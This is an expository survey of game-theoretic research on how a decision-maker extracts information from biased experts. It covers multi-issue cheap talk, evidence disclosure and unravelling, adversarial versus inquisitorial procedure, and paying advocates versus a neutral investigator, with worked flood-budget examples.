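The disagreement is therefore about how a legislature would react to conflicting advice. For full revelation, the legislature must respond to two nearly identical recommendations by choosing a policy about 2b away from both. Krehbiel (2001), in *Plausibility of Signals by a Heterogeneous Committee*, replied that the signalling in Krishna and Morgan's key result is distinctly less plausible than in the earlier work. He has a good case, since informed people often produce slightly different estimates for innocent reasons. But in the earlier equilibrium the legislature ignores both recommendations when they conflict, which is also odd when the two almost agree.

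The committee may itself depend on an interested party for its information. Ambrus, Azevedo and colleagues (2013), in *Legislative committees as information intermediaries*, study a committee that has to question a lobbyist, and find that the chamber may do best to appoint a biased committee. In this setting, which rule is better depends on the lobbyist's bias.

### Two issues and two questions

Real committees are often more extreme than the chamber they advise. Battaglini cites Krehbiel's finding that about a third of the congressional committees he examined, including Armed Services and Education and Labor, had a significant ideological bias. If extreme members reveal little, it is hard to see why a legislature would rely on such committees for information. Battaglini argues that this puzzle arises because the theory had considered only one issue at a time. In the published version of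 the paper, Battaglini (2002) proves that with more than one issue, two experts can reveal everything for almost any pair of biases, however large.

Suppose the minister has to set two budgets, one for river walls and one for drainage, and measures both in units of €10 million. The right budgets are 3 for walls and 5 for drainage, or (3, 5). A water engineer wants 2 more than the right amount for walls and 1 more for drainage, so his bias is (2, 1). A builder wants 1 more than the right amount for walls and 1 less for drainage, so his bias is (1, −1). For now, assume that each budget can be any number, even a negative one.

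She asks each man one question about the need for walls, w, and the need for drainage, d. The engineer must report w − d, and the honest answer is 3 − 5 = −2. The builder must report 2w + d, and the honest answer is 2 × 3 + 5 = 11. Adding the two answers gives her 3w = 9, so w = 3 and d = 5.

The questions are chosen so that each man reports the component of the state along the other man's bias. The engineer reports the component in the direction (1, −1), and the builder reports the component in the direction (2, 1).

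If the builder is honest, the engineer can change w − d but not 2w + d, which stays at 11. Whatever he says, the decision will have the form (3 + t, 5 − 2t), and he chooses t. More money for walls costs him twice as much in drainage, and since he cares twice as much about overspending on walls, the exchange is worth nothing to him. His ideal is (5, 6), and the squared distance from it to the decision is

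(t − 2)² + (−2t − 1)² = 5t² + 5,

which is smallest when t = 0. He therefore tells the truth.

The builder can change 2w + d but not w − d, so he can only raise or lower both budgets by the same amount s. His ideal is (4, 4), and his squared distance from it is (s − 1)² + (s + 1)² = 2s² + 2, which is again smallest at s = 0. Larger biases do not change either result. If the engineer's bias were (200, 100) instead of (2, 1), his squared distance would be 5t² + 50,000, and he would still choose t = 0.

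The experts must report simultaneously in this example. Suppose the engineer speaks first, in public, and says −1 instead of −2. The builder's best answer is then 11.5, which leads to budgets of 3.5 and 4.5. The engineer's loss falls from 5 to 4.5 and the builder's from 2 to 0.5, but the minister is worse off. The angle between the experts' biases is about 72 degrees, and Miura showed that when the angle is below 90 degrees, no rule reveals the whole truth if the experts speak in turn. Battaglini shows that his two questions still work when the experts answer in turn if their biases are at right angles.

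This arrangement is better in several ways than any available on a single issue. Any two answers correspond to some pair of budgets, so the minister never receives an impossible combination and needs no threats. A small mistake by one expert causes only a small error. Each expert also strictly prefers the truth to any lie, whereas under the lower-figure rule he was indifferent. For these reasons, the equilibrium survives rare random mistakes.

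The arrangement fails if the two biases lie along the same line, because the minister would then be asking both men the same question. Battaglini stresses that even the slightest difference in direction is enough for it to work, which is true if the experts make no errors. But when the biases lie along nearly the same line, small errors in the answers can cause large errors in the minister's decision. With biases of (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), an error of €1 million in either answer changes the drainage budget by €10 million.

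Battaglini's opening example is the 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act in the House of Representatives. Environmental groups presented evidence about health and the environment, the car industry talked about jobs, and together they conveyed a good deal of information. The example fairly illustrates experts who cover different issues, but it does not quite match the equilibrium. There, the decision-maker listens to each side on the issue where its bias gives it no reason to mislead, which in this case would literally mean asking the environmental groups about unemployment.

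He concludes that the direction in which committee members' preferences differ from the chamber's matters more than how far they differ. Two extreme members can be very informative if their biases concern different issues. He suggests that empirical studies look for such differences instead of measuring only how extreme each committee is.

### When there are limits on what the minister can do

Real budgets cannot be negative or unlimited, and these limits matter. Ambrus and Takahashi consider a policymaker who divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants too much for education, a right-wing analyst wants too much for the military, and neither has a special interest in healthcare. Under Battaglini's method, the policymaker would base education spending on the right-wing analyst's report and military spending on the left-wing analyst's, and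 give healthcare the rest.

Suppose the right figures are 50 for education, 40 for the military and 10 for healthcare. If the left-wing analyst truthfully reports 40 for the military and the right-wing analyst falsely reports 70 for education, the reports add up to 110 out of 100. The policymaker again faces a combination that should never occur, and she needs a response that rewards neither analyst.

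In this case she can threaten to give the entire budget to healthcare, which would leave the left-wing analyst nothing for education and the right-wing analyst nothing for the military. No outcome is worse for either of them, so the threat keeps both honest however strong their biases. Ambrus and Takahashi prove more generally that when the possible decisions are limited and the biases may be arbitrarily large, full revelation is possible exactly when the experts share a worst decision. On a single issue, two experts who both want more always share zero as their worst decision, whereas two experts never share one if one wants more and the other wants less.

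The engineer and the builder share no such decision. If each budget must lie between 0 and 10, the engineer's worst outcome is nothing for either purpose, and the builder's is nothing for walls and 10 for drainage. Full revelation is still possible because their biases are small enough. Ambrus and Takahashi show that it is always possible if the lengths of the two biases add up to no more than half the greatest distance between two states. Here the lengths add up to about 3.7, and half the greatest distance is about 7.1.

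If both biases are six times as large, the experts can no longer be made to reveal the whole truth. Suppose the engineer reports (0, 0.1) and the builder reports (0, 0). If the need is (0, 0), an engineer with a bias of (12, 6) prefers every other possible decision to the right one, so the minister can avoid rewarding his lie only by choosing (0, 0). But if the need is (0, 0.1), the builder is the one lying, and choosing (0, 0) rewards him, so no decision deters both men. If the space were unlimited, the same two experts would tell her everything.

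Limits on the possible decisions do harm when biases are large because, within those limits, an expert with a very large bias cares almost only about how far the decision goes in his preferred direction. Ambrus and Takahashi credit this observation to Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin, who showed in 2007 that a lone expert advising on several issues may convey almost nothing as his bias grows. But when there are two experts whose biases are not exactly opposite, both favour some direction. Under mild conditions, Ambrus and Takahashi construct an equilibrium that uses this shared direction to draw out a certain amount of information however large the biases become.

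Harsh penalties are also a problem again. Ambrus and Takahashi require the decision to approach the right one whenever the two experts' observations approach the same state, so that a small error does little damage. Once budgets are limited, this requirement rules out full revelation by the engineer and the builder, even with their original small biases. If the possible decisions on two issues form a region with a smooth edge, such as a disc, it rules out full revelation for any two biases that do not point in exactly the same direction.

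### When the minister does not know the biases

For Battaglini's two questions to work, the minister must also know exactly which way each expert leans. Suppose she believes the engineer's bias is (2, 1), but it is really (2, 2). Asked the question designed for (2, 1), he answers −3.2 instead of −2. She then spends 2.6 on walls and 5.8 on drainage, which he prefers to what she would spend if he told the truth.

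Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, deal with both difficulties at once. Their decision-maker has a limited set of options and knows only the range of directions in which each expert may be biased. The bias may be of any size. They propose a "min rule", which extends the lower-figure rule to several issues.

In the budget example, each analyst reports a complete budget. The policymaker gives education and the military the lower of the two amounts reported for each, and gives healthcare the remainder. This allocation never exceeds the budget. If the reports nearly agree, it is close to both, so she no longer has to threaten to give everything to healthcare.

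She compares the engineer's and the builder's reports on the two measures that matter to them, 2w + d and w − d, and takes the lower value of each. Suppose the engineer reports (3, 5) and the builder reports (3, 4). The lower values are 10 and −2, which gives about 2.67 for walls and 4.67 for drainage. Both men want more for walls, so she punishes a disagreement about drainage by building slightly less wall than either recommended. Whichever man lied is worse off than if he had told the truth. Such a small punishment cannot work on two experts with opposite biases on a single issue, because every small change in the budget pleases one of them.

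The rule breaks down when there is no wall left to cut. If the reports are (0, 5) and (0, 4), the calculation gives −0.33 for walls. Meyer and colleagues express this as the local deterrence condition, which applies to the edge of the set of possible decisions. The condition fails at a smooth point on the edge if an arrow from that point straight into the set lies strictly between the directions of the two biases. Every move into the set or along the edge then pleases at least one expert. The condition fails here because the arrow from the edge where walls get nothing points towards more wall, which lies between (2, 1) and (1, −1). The condition holds everywhere in the budget example.

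When the directions of the biases are known but their sizes are not, the condition is necessary and sufficient for full revelation, apart from a technical requirement when there are more than two issues. The condition concerns only small lies, but Meyer and colleagues prove that if the decision-maker can deter those, she can deter large ones too. They also find that in their setting she loses nothing by avoiding harsh penalties, because if a distant decision is worse for both experts however strongly they are biased, so is a small step towards it.

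With two issues, uncertainty about the directions of the experts' biases requires only a small change. Suppose the minister knows that each expert wants too much for walls, and that his bias on drainage, up or down, is no larger than his bias on walls. The most extreme directions his bias can take are then (1, 1) and (1, −1), so she uses the lower of the two reported totals, w + d, and the lower of the two reported differences, w − d. If the need is (3, 5) and only one expert lies, he cannot raise the total above 8 or the difference above −2. Every bias in the range makes him want at least one of them higher and neither lower. If the engineer with the bias of (2, 2) tries to obtain (2.6, 5.8), he now gets (2.4, 5.6), which is worse for him than the (3, 5) he would get by telling the truth.

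With more issues the rule becomes more complicated. Meyer and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that full revelation is possible exactly when, for every pair of directions in the range, it would be possible if the minister knew that pair. A wide range is thus no worse than the most difficult pair it contains. Unfortunately, full revelation is very difficult when the two experts lean in exactly opposite directions, so it is also very difficult when she cannot rule that out.

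Meyer and colleagues have in mind mistakes that nobody expects. Their experts assume that both of them see the state perfectly, and the rule limits the damage if they turn out to be slightly wrong. Experts who do expect errors have the same reason to exaggerate as under the lower-figure rule, since a report that is too high on both measures leaves the decision to the other expert. Battaglini's questions handle expected errors better, but they need known directions and unlimited budgets. Ambrus and Lu report that Battaglini later obtained full revelation even with small errors in every observation, in a model where the minister also begins with no idea which needs are more likely.

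## Does competition bring out evidence that can be hidden but not forged?

So far the minister has had only the experts' word. Now suppose her adviser has hard evidence, a survey that shows exactly how much money the flood defences need. She knows he has it and that he wants to spend too much.

She can then learn the need from him alone. He hides the survey only if he prefers the budget she sets when he is silent to the right one. Since he wants too much, that budget must be higher than every need he hides. But she should set it at the average of those needs, and an average cannot be higher than every number in it. He therefore hides nothing, except perhaps a need of zero, which she would infer anyway.

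Economists call this unravelling, because the reason to stay silent disappears step by step. Suppose a contractor always wants more money, and the minister spends €50 million whenever he is silent. He would then show her every survey that put the need above €50 million. His silence would therefore mean a need below that, so she would cut the budget to €25 million, he would show every survey above €25 million, and so on down to zero. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) credits the argument to papers by Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and Paul Milgrom from 1980 and 1981.

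Vague evidence fails for the same reason. If the contractor shows only the pages proving that the need is at least €30 million, she should assume that it is exactly €30 million. Even a bias of €25 million or more does no harm here, although it made a lone adviser useless when he could only talk.

### When silence proves little

Unravelling requires that showing the evidence cost little or nothing. Suppose showing the survey costs the contractor as much as losing €5 million of the budget. He would not show a survey that put the need at €3 million, even if silence brought him nothing. In equilibrium, the decision-maker spends €5 million when he is silent, and he shows only surveys above €10 million. But a cost does not always prevent full disclosure. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), full disclosure remains an equilibrium as long as the cost never exceeds how much more the evidence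 is worth to its holder than the worst possible news would be.

The minister may also have too few options. Suppose she can only build a flood barrier or not, and it is worth building only if the need is at least €60 million. The adviser wants it built if the need is at least 20. If he proves only that the need is at least 20, the average of the remaining possibilities is 60, which is just enough for her to build. An adviser whose survey gives 80 has no reason to show more, because he gets the barrier anyway, so she cannot tell him from one whose survey gives 30. There is also an equilibrium in which she assumes the lowest need his evidence allows, so he has to prove that it is at least 60, but nothing guarantees that they will reach it. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies lone experts who exploit a short list of options in this way.

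In practice the adviser may have no survey. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes the common theme of research on this case, which is that unravelling fails when the decision-maker is unsure how much evidence the expert has and the expert cannot prove that he has none. Suppose the contractor has a survey with probability 0.8. He may now be silent because he has no survey, so she should not cut the budget to zero. The equilibrium budget after silence is about €31 million, and he hides every survey below that figure. Her expected loss is 0.032, compared with 0.083 without advice and zero if she were sure that he had a survey.

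All of this also assumes that the minister considers why the contractor is silent. If she is naive and treats his silence as uninformative, she spends €50 million, so he hides every survey below 50.

### How an opponent protects a naive decision-maker

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that competition can make up for a decision-maker's naivety. This works if, whenever her decision would be wrong, at least one informed party prefers the right one. That party then gains by producing the evidence, so she only has to recognise proof when she sees it.

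The barrier provides a two-party example, which follows a short version of the argument in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026). The adviser would build if the need is at least €20 million, and a treasury official only if it is at least €80 million. The right threshold is €60 million. Both hold the survey and can show it at no cost.

| Need (€ million) | Right decision | Who would correct a mistake |
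|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | do not build | either man |
| 20 to 60 | do not build | the official |
| 60 to 80 | build | the adviser |
| Above 80 | build | either man |

The minister therefore decides correctly whatever the need, without having to know what either man wants or why one of them is silent. If she consulted only the adviser, she could go wrong only when the need was between 20 and 60, where his interests conflict with hers. The official reveals the evidence in that range.

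This result holds in every equilibrium, unlike full revelation by cheap talk, and it holds even when the experts are extremists. An official who never wants to build will produce the survey whenever it shows that the barrier is a waste of money, and an adviser who always wants to build will produce it whenever it shows that the barrier is worth the money.

Two experts with similar biases, by contrast, do not protect a naive minister. If she is about to overspend slightly and both experts are pleased, neither will show her the survey. Such a pair was the easiest to handle when the experts sent sealed letters. If she must set several budgets, even experts with opposed biases may welcome the same mistake, as with the taxes on wine and whisky.

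The other conditions are demanding too. Someone who would gain from correcting the mistake must hold the proof and be able to show it with little trouble or expense. The proof must also be genuine. In Sanesi and Vaccari's main model, news sources can falsify their reports, but a source loses more the bigger its lie. When Sanesi and Vaccari use the same test to select equilibria with one source and with two, adding an opposing source improves the audience's decisions if that source loses enough by lying. Otherwise it may introduce distortions of its own. They also find that a sufficiently sceptical audience can do better with one source than with two.

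### The burden of proof

Courts in common-law countries use an adversarial procedure, in which the two sides present their evidence, while judges in many civil-law countries investigate for themselves. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared the two methods when neither side is sure to have evidence. He found the adversarial procedure strictly better, even when the arbitrator who investigates is on average as well informed as the two parties. He attributed this to the arbitrator's freedom to assign the burden of proof, which determines who loses if nobody proves anything.

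Suppose the question is whether an embankment must be replaced, and both answers are equally likely. If it must be replaced, the engineer has proof with probability 0.9 and will show it. If it is sound, the official has proof with probability 0.5 and will show it. When neither man shows proof, the more likely explanation is that the embankment is sound and the official has no proof. The minister should therefore put the burden of proof on the engineer and leave the embankment alone if he shows none. She is wrong only if it needs replacing and he has no proof, which happens 5 percent of the time.

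If she relies on a neutral investigator who finds the answer with probability 0.7, the average of the two, she has to guess in the remaining 30 percent of cases and is wrong in 15 percent of all cases. She can infer a good deal from the silence of a well-informed party who wants the embankment replaced, but nothing from an investigator's failure to find evidence. If she put the burden on the official instead, she would be wrong 25 percent of the time, so the advantage depends on her knowing which party is better informed.

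In this example, raising the official's chance of having proof from 0.5 to 0.6 changes nothing, because she already rules in his favour when nobody has proof. Raising the engineer's chance from 0.9 to 1 removes all the remaining mistakes. With an investigator, each increase of 0.1 prevents the same number of mistakes on average. Shin's 1996 draft attributes the superiority of the adversarial procedure to a difference of this kind, in which a party's information brings increasing returns and the investigator's does not.

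In the same example, if both parties had proof with probability 0.7, independently of each other, at least one of them would know the answer 91 percent of the time. Yet the minister would still be wrong in 15 percent of cases, the same as with the investigator, because each party hides evidence that hurts him and an investigator does not. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weigh the parties' better information against the investigator's neutrality. In their model, the adversarial court compares the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, while the investigator averages everything he finds. They conclude that neither method is always better. Both comparisons are about how well a court uses evidence, not how to reward people for finding it.

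A burden of proof can also be a matter of degree. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, considers an arbitrator who sets an amount of compensation. The flood budget works the same way. Suppose there is a 0.8 probability that the contractor, who always wants more, has seen a survey. An official who always wants less may have seen the same one.

| Chance that the official has seen the survey | Budget if both are silent | Minister's expected loss |
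|---|---|---|
| 0 | €31 million | 0.032 |
| 0.4 | €37 million | 0.027 |
| 0.8 | €50 million | 0.017 |

The contractor's silence counts against him when he is better informed than the official. As the official becomes better informed, it counts against him less, so he hides more: first every survey below 31, then every one below 37, and finally every one below 50. In this example the minister still gains overall, because the official reveals what the contractor hides, but she sees some surveys less often. In the second row, surveys between 31 and 37 come to light four times in ten, compared with eight in ten when she had the contractor alone.

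### When it costs something to show evidence, or to hide it

The contractor's reaction suggests that an opponent can make an expert less forthcoming. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, identify when this happens if the experts hold different evidence. The state in their model has two values, such as whether or not the embankment must be replaced. Each expert may or may not have a test report. The reports are independent given the state, so two tests agree only because they are of the same embankment. An expert with a report can show it or claim to have none. Both experts choose at the same time, after seeing their own reports, so neither can commit beforehand to publishing.

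The minister's final belief is the probability that the embankment must be replaced. The engineer wants this as high as possible and the official wants it as low as possible, and each percentage point matters equally to them. Showing a report may also cost money, for example in lawyers' fees or lost trade secrets. Hiding one may instead bring a guilty conscience or the risk of a penalty. Kartik and colleagues mention Honda, which American regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of claims of death and injury.

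In every case, the engineer shows reports that are favourable enough and hides the rest. The key report is the one at the borderline, which he is equally willing to show or hide.

If neither showing nor hiding a report costs anything, his borderline report supports exactly the belief that the minister forms when he is silent. He and the minister then agree about the embankment, so he does not expect the official's evidence to raise or lower her belief on average. He therefore makes the same choice as he would if he were the only expert. Each expert reveals as much as before, so the minister is better off with two.

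If showing a report costs the engineer something, he hides some reports that would leave her with a belief better for him than the one she forms from his silence. When he has a report he is only just willing to hide, he is therefore more confident than she is that the embankment must be replaced. He expects any further evidence to bring her closer to his view, since he thinks that view is right. If someone else were certain to reveal the truth, his silence would lead on average to the same belief that his report supports, and he would save the cost of showing it. So the more the other expert reveals, the less the engineer shows.

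A penalty for hiding has the reverse effect. The borderline report is now worse for the engineer than the belief she forms from his silence, and he hides it only if the difference makes up for the penalty. He expects the other expert's evidence to reduce that difference, so he hides less. Each expert therefore shows more when the other does.

None of this depends on which way the second expert leans, even though an opponent shows only evidence that hurts the engineer. An opponent's silence helps the engineer, and an engineer who believes the embankment must be replaced expects the official to have little to show.

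### How an opposing expert can leave the minister worse off

Kartik and colleagues give an example in which this reasoning makes two opposed experts worse than one. The minister initially believes there is a 50 percent chance that the embankment must be replaced. Each expert has a report with probability 0.8, and the report supports a chance of 100, 70, 30 or 0 percent. Showing the report is as bad for an expert as having the minister's belief move 36 percentage points against that expert's side.

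Suppose she consults only the engineer, and his report supports a belief of 70 percent. If he hides it, her belief will be 31 percent, and he gets 31. If he shows it, he gets 70 minus the 36 he loses by showing it, or 34. Since 34 is more than 31, he shows it. Her expected loss, the average squared error in her belief, is 0.1864, compared with 0.25 without advice.

Now she consults the official as well. Assume for the moment that he shows a report only if it proves that the embankment is sound. Her belief falls to zero if he shows one and rises from 31 to 37 percent if he is silent. She sees a 17 percent chance that he has such proof, so she expects her belief to stay at 31 percent on average. The engineer knows what his own report says and puts that chance at only 7 percent. He therefore hides his report, because he expects that to leave her belief at 34.1 percent on average, slightly better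 for him than the 34 percent he would get by showing it.

The official reasons in the same way, and in the only equilibrium each man shows only conclusive proof. The minister's loss is 0.19, more than she would lose with either man alone. She can't easily protect herself by ignoring one of them, as she could with cheap talk, because she can't disregard a proof once she has seen it, and the engineer knows this.

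The harm in the example is small, about 2 percent of her loss, and arises only with a high cost and carefully chosen numbers. The example proves that competition can leave her worse off, not that it usually does. Raising the cost further can also reduce her loss. If it rises from 36 to 38 points, there is an equilibrium in which the official gives up altogether, the engineer shows his 70 percent report again, and her loss returns to 0.1864.

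Kartik and colleagues find that the same forces operate when there are more than two experts and when the minister is unsure which way each one leans. With no costs, or with penalties for hiding, every additional expert helps her. The results depend more on the other assumptions. If the experts care more about some changes in her belief than others, costs can have the opposite effect, although without costs each expert still behaves as he would alone. If two opposed experts would hold the same report instead of independent ones, each hides it more than he would alone, as the contractor did, even when showing it is free.

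### What this means for adversarial procedure

In Shin's model, the parties can present their evidence at no cost. Litigants usually pay heavily to prepare theirs, and Kartik and colleagues present their result as a qualification of Shin's case for adversarial procedure. Emons and Fluet (2016), in *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, reach a similar conclusion using a model in which both parties know the truth for certain but each has to pay to prove it. They show that the decision-maker may do better by hearing only one of them.

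Suppose the need is most likely to be around €50 million and becomes steadily less likely towards 0 and €100 million. Either party will go to the trouble of proving the need only if doing so moves the budget in its favour by more than €10 million. If the minister consults both the engineer and the official, she spends €50 million when neither reports anything. Neither therefore corrects her when the need is between €40 million and €60 million. Needs in this range are the most likely, and they arise 36 percent of the time.

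If she hears only the official, she can put the whole burden of proof on him by spending €80 million when he is silent. He then proves any need below €70 million. She remains uninformed only when the need is above 70, which happens 18 percent of the time, and her expected loss falls by about a fifth. She could not achieve this by hearing both men and simply promising to spend 80 if they were silent. They would know that silence meant a need between 70 and 90, and that she would want to spend less than 80 because lower needs in that range are more likely.

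The case for hearing both sides is therefore strongest where evidence is easy to present and hard or risky to hide. Kartik and colleagues give the example of American prosecutors, who have a duty to hand over evidence that helps the defence. Such a duty makes each party disclose more and makes each additional party more useful to the court.

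## Why hire two advocates instead of one neutral investigator?

Shin compared two parties with a neutral investigator, but in his model each of them simply has evidence or doesn't. Often somebody has to search for it, and the minister can't see how hard that person searches. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) find that it can then be cheaper to hire two advocates, each rewarded for making the case for one side, than one investigator who looks into both. Neither the advocates nor the investigator initially cares which decision she makes, so the advocates take sides only because she pays them to.

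Suppose she divides a fixed sum between river walls and drainage. She can keep the present split or move money from one to the other. There may be evidence that the walls are in worse shape than she thinks, and, independently, there may be similar evidence about the drains. If she sees evidence for only one, she moves money to it. She keeps the present split if she sees no evidence, or if she sees evidence for both, because the two cancel out.

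A search for either kind of evidence costs K, here €1,000 worth of effort, and succeeds with probability x, here 0.3. The stakes are high enough that the decision maker wants both searches done. She can't check whether anyone has searched, and for now her payments can depend only on her final decision. One reason for this restriction is that it is hard to write down in advance what will count as good evidence. A lawyer's fee, for example, may depend on whether he wins, but it rarely depends on the quality of his arguments.

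### Evidence that cancels out

Suppose she hires one investigator. Paying him when the split stays the same would reward him for doing nothing, so she offers him a prize whenever she moves money in either direction.

If he makes only one search, he wins the prize with probability x = 0.3. A second search helps him if it succeeds and the first one fails, which has probability x(1 − x), or 0.21. It hurts him if both succeed, which has probability x², or 0.09, because the evidence cancels out and he loses a prize he would have won. The second search therefore raises his chance of winning by x(1 − 2x), or 0.12. Since it costs him K = €1,000, he will make it only if the prize is at least K/(x(1 − 2x)), or €8,333. When he makes both searches, she moves money 42 percent of the time, so she expects to pay €3,500 for work that costs him €2,000.

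Economists call the extra €1,500 a rent. She could recover it by charging him for the job, but the model rules out negative payments. A more serious problem arises when evidence is easier to find. Once x reaches 1/2, the second search is at least as likely to lose him the prize as to win it, so no prize will persuade him to do both searches. Paying him for the status quo doesn't solve this either, because she would have to pay more for it than for a change, and he would then do best by not searching at all.

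Even the €8,333 prize works only if he has to decide on both searches before he sees the result of either. If he can search for one kind of evidence and then the other, he stops as soon as he finds something.

Now suppose she hires one advocate for the walls and another for drainage, and pays each only if she moves money to his cause. An advocate who doesn't search is never paid. If both search, each is paid when he finds evidence and the other doesn't, which has probability x(1 − x), or 0.21. A prize of K/(x(1 − x)), or €4,762, is therefore enough to make searching worthwhile. Each expects to receive €1,000, which equals the cost of his search, so she pays €2,000 on average. An advocate can lose the prize if the other also finds evidence, but his own evidence never counts against him.

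| Chance x that a search succeeds | Prize for one investigator | His expected pay | Prize for each advocate | Expected pay of both advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | €12,500 | €2,250 | €11,111 | €2,000 |
| 0.2 | €8,333 | €2,667 | €6,250 | €2,000 |
| 0.3 | €8,333 | €3,500 | €4,762 | €2,000 |
| 0.4 | €12,500 | €6,000 | €4,167 | €2,000 |
| 0.5 | no prize works | – | €4,000 | €2,000 |

The advantage is small when searches rarely succeed, because evidence for both causes is then seldom found. It also depends on the investigator needing a prize to motivate him. If he is conscientious enough to look into both causes for a flat fee of €2,000, the minister gains nothing by hiring advocates.

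### If she could pay for the evidence itself

The advantage also disappears if the minister can pay for evidence directly. She could then promise a single investigator K/x, or €3,333, for each piece he finds. Finding a second piece would double his pay instead of reducing it to zero, so he would make both searches, and she would again pay €2,000 on average. Real rewards often depend on both the decision and the evidence. The career of a minister who argues for his own department depends mainly on what he wins for it, but colleagues may also remember whether he argued well.

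Cost can still be a reason to prefer partisan agents. In *Partisan Advocates*, Kim (2014) extends the model to contracts that depend on the information provided and finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially when they act as advocates.

*Brave New Data* (2026) studies a buyer who hires a single expert and pays only for certificates, each proving that one of two states is true. The expert starts with private information about which state is more likely. If searching is cheap, the buyer does best to offer the same reward for either certificate. If it is more expensive, the best contract rewards only one kind, even though the two states are otherwise alike. This contract makes the buyer's decisions somewhat less accurate but lowers the expected payments. So a buyer who can pay for evidence may still want an expert who looks mainly for one answer, without hiring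 anyone to look for the other.

### Searching one after the other

In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the two advocates search once, at the same time, but in many institutions advocates take turns. In most European countries, for example, spending ministries first argue for larger budgets, and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains this by giving the advocates more time.

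Suppose the advocates have two months to search. Evidence for each cause exists with probability 0.5, and if it exists, a month's search finds it with probability 0.6. The chance of success in the first month is therefore 0.3, as before. If an advocate finds nothing that month, the evidence probably doesn't exist, and his chance of finding it in the second month falls to about 0.17. Each month of searching costs him €1,000.

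If the walls advocate announces a find after the first month, the best the drainage advocate can do is cancel it out and preserve the present split. He will stop looking if the minister pays him nothing for that, so she must promise him €5,833 if the split stays as it is.

But the split also stays the same when nobody finds anything, so an advocate can now earn money by doing nothing. To keep him searching, she has to raise his prize for winning to €11,667. Each advocate then expects to receive €5,833 for work that costs him €1,700 on average. She could avoid this by waiting to see who finds something and then hiring a third person to take over. Offering the other advocate a new contract instead wouldn't work, because both would put off searching until the second month.

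A simpler solution is to let the walls advocate search in the first month and the drainage advocate in the second. She can set the drainage advocate's terms after seeing what the walls advocate has found. She offers him €3,333 for keeping the split if there is evidence for the walls, and €3,333 for moving money to drainage if there is none. Either way, he earns the money exactly when he finds evidence, so payment by decision works as well as payment by evidence, and neither advocate receives a rent.

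The drawback is that each cause gets only one month of attention. The minister can give each advocate two months, but the decision then takes four. The advocates also regain some rent, because a prize large enough to keep an advocate searching in his less promising second month overpays him if he succeeds in the first. Beniers and colleagues note that this part of the rent would remain even if the minister could pay for evidence directly.

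| How the advocates search | Months needed | Chance of finding evidence that exists | Expected pay of both | Cost of their work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together, announcing finds at once | 2 | 84% | €11,667 | €3,400 |
| Together, showing finds only at the end | 2 | 84% | €4,900 | €3,400 |
| In turn, one month each | 2 | 60% | €2,000 | €2,000 |
| In turn, two months each | 4 | 84% | €4,900 | €3,400 |

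The second row suggests an alternative to taking turns. If the advocates can keep their finds secret until the end, the minister gets the same search for the same price as in the last row, but in half the time. Beniers and colleagues derive the rent for this case but don't recommend this arrangement, and it would fail if news of a find leaked.

Having the advocates investigate one after the other can also save work when the decision is yes or no. A minister who is inclined to reject a project can first ask for arguments in its favour. If nobody finds any, she doesn't need to pay anyone to look for arguments against it.

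### When searchers can hide what they find

So far, the minister sees all the evidence that anyone finds. Suppose instead that the investigator can hide evidence. If he finds some for both causes, he will show her only one piece, since that wins him the prize. A second search can then no longer hurt him, so a prize of €4,762 is enough to make him do both searches, and his expected pay falls from €3,500 to €2,429. But 9 percent of the time, the minister moves money when she should have kept the split.

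The decision maker may even prefer an investigator who can hide evidence. If x is 0.6, an investigator who has to show everything makes only one search, which gives her just a 40 percent chance of making the decision that both searches together would support. An investigator who can hide evidence makes both searches, which raises that chance to 64 percent.

Advocates have nothing to hide as long as each can find only evidence for his own cause. But the walls advocate may find a collapsed drain while inspecting the river bank, and he has no reason to report it. Suppose the drainage advocate has missed it. If the walls advocate has no evidence for his own cause, the decision-maker keeps the present split when she should move money to drainage. If he does have such evidence, she moves money to the walls when she should keep the split. A more impartial investigator would have some reason to tell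 her about the drain.

*Decision Rules and Information Provision* (Iossa and Palumbo, 2002) quantifies the effect of such silence. In its model, only one of two sides is in the right, and each of two searches finds proof with the same probability, say 0.7. The decision-maker sees no proof 30 percent of the time if each side makes one search, compared with 9 percent if an honest investigator makes both. The investigator works for a fixed wage, so this comparison leaves out the cost of motivating him, which was the reason for hiring advocates.

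Iossa and Palumbo then suppose that a biased judge may make the decision, and allow the losing side to appeal. An appeal starts a new search, which is more likely to succeed if somebody found proof the first time. If an honest investigator reported nothing, then no proof was found, and an appeal is unlikely to help. If the parties did the searching, the winner may have found proof and hidden it. When the engineer is in the right but has found nothing, there is a 70 percent chance that the official has done this. The engineer therefore has more reason to appeal, and a judge who abuses his power is more likely to get caught.

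Some researchers conclude that the parties should supply the evidence when the judge has wide discretion, and that a neutral investigator should supply it when strict rules bind the judge. They see this pattern in common-law and civil-law courts, and in American and European competition policy. The pattern fits their model, but it is weak evidence for the model because legal systems differ in many other ways.

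Dewatripont and Tirole also argue that two advocates have reason to appeal a judge's mistakes in either direction, while an investigator rewarded for any change to the status quo has reason to appeal only when the judge wrongly keeps it. Palumbo (2004), in *Optimal Duplication of Effort in Advocacy Systems*, finds that advocates also watch each other for manipulation of the evidence. In her model, this works better than fining an investigator caught manipulating evidence or paying an agency to monitor him.

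These results depend on the minister's control over what each advocate earns. In *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017), she can't promise prizes. The experts already have a stake in her decision, pay for their own searches and can hide what they find. Each expert searches less when he expects the others to search more.

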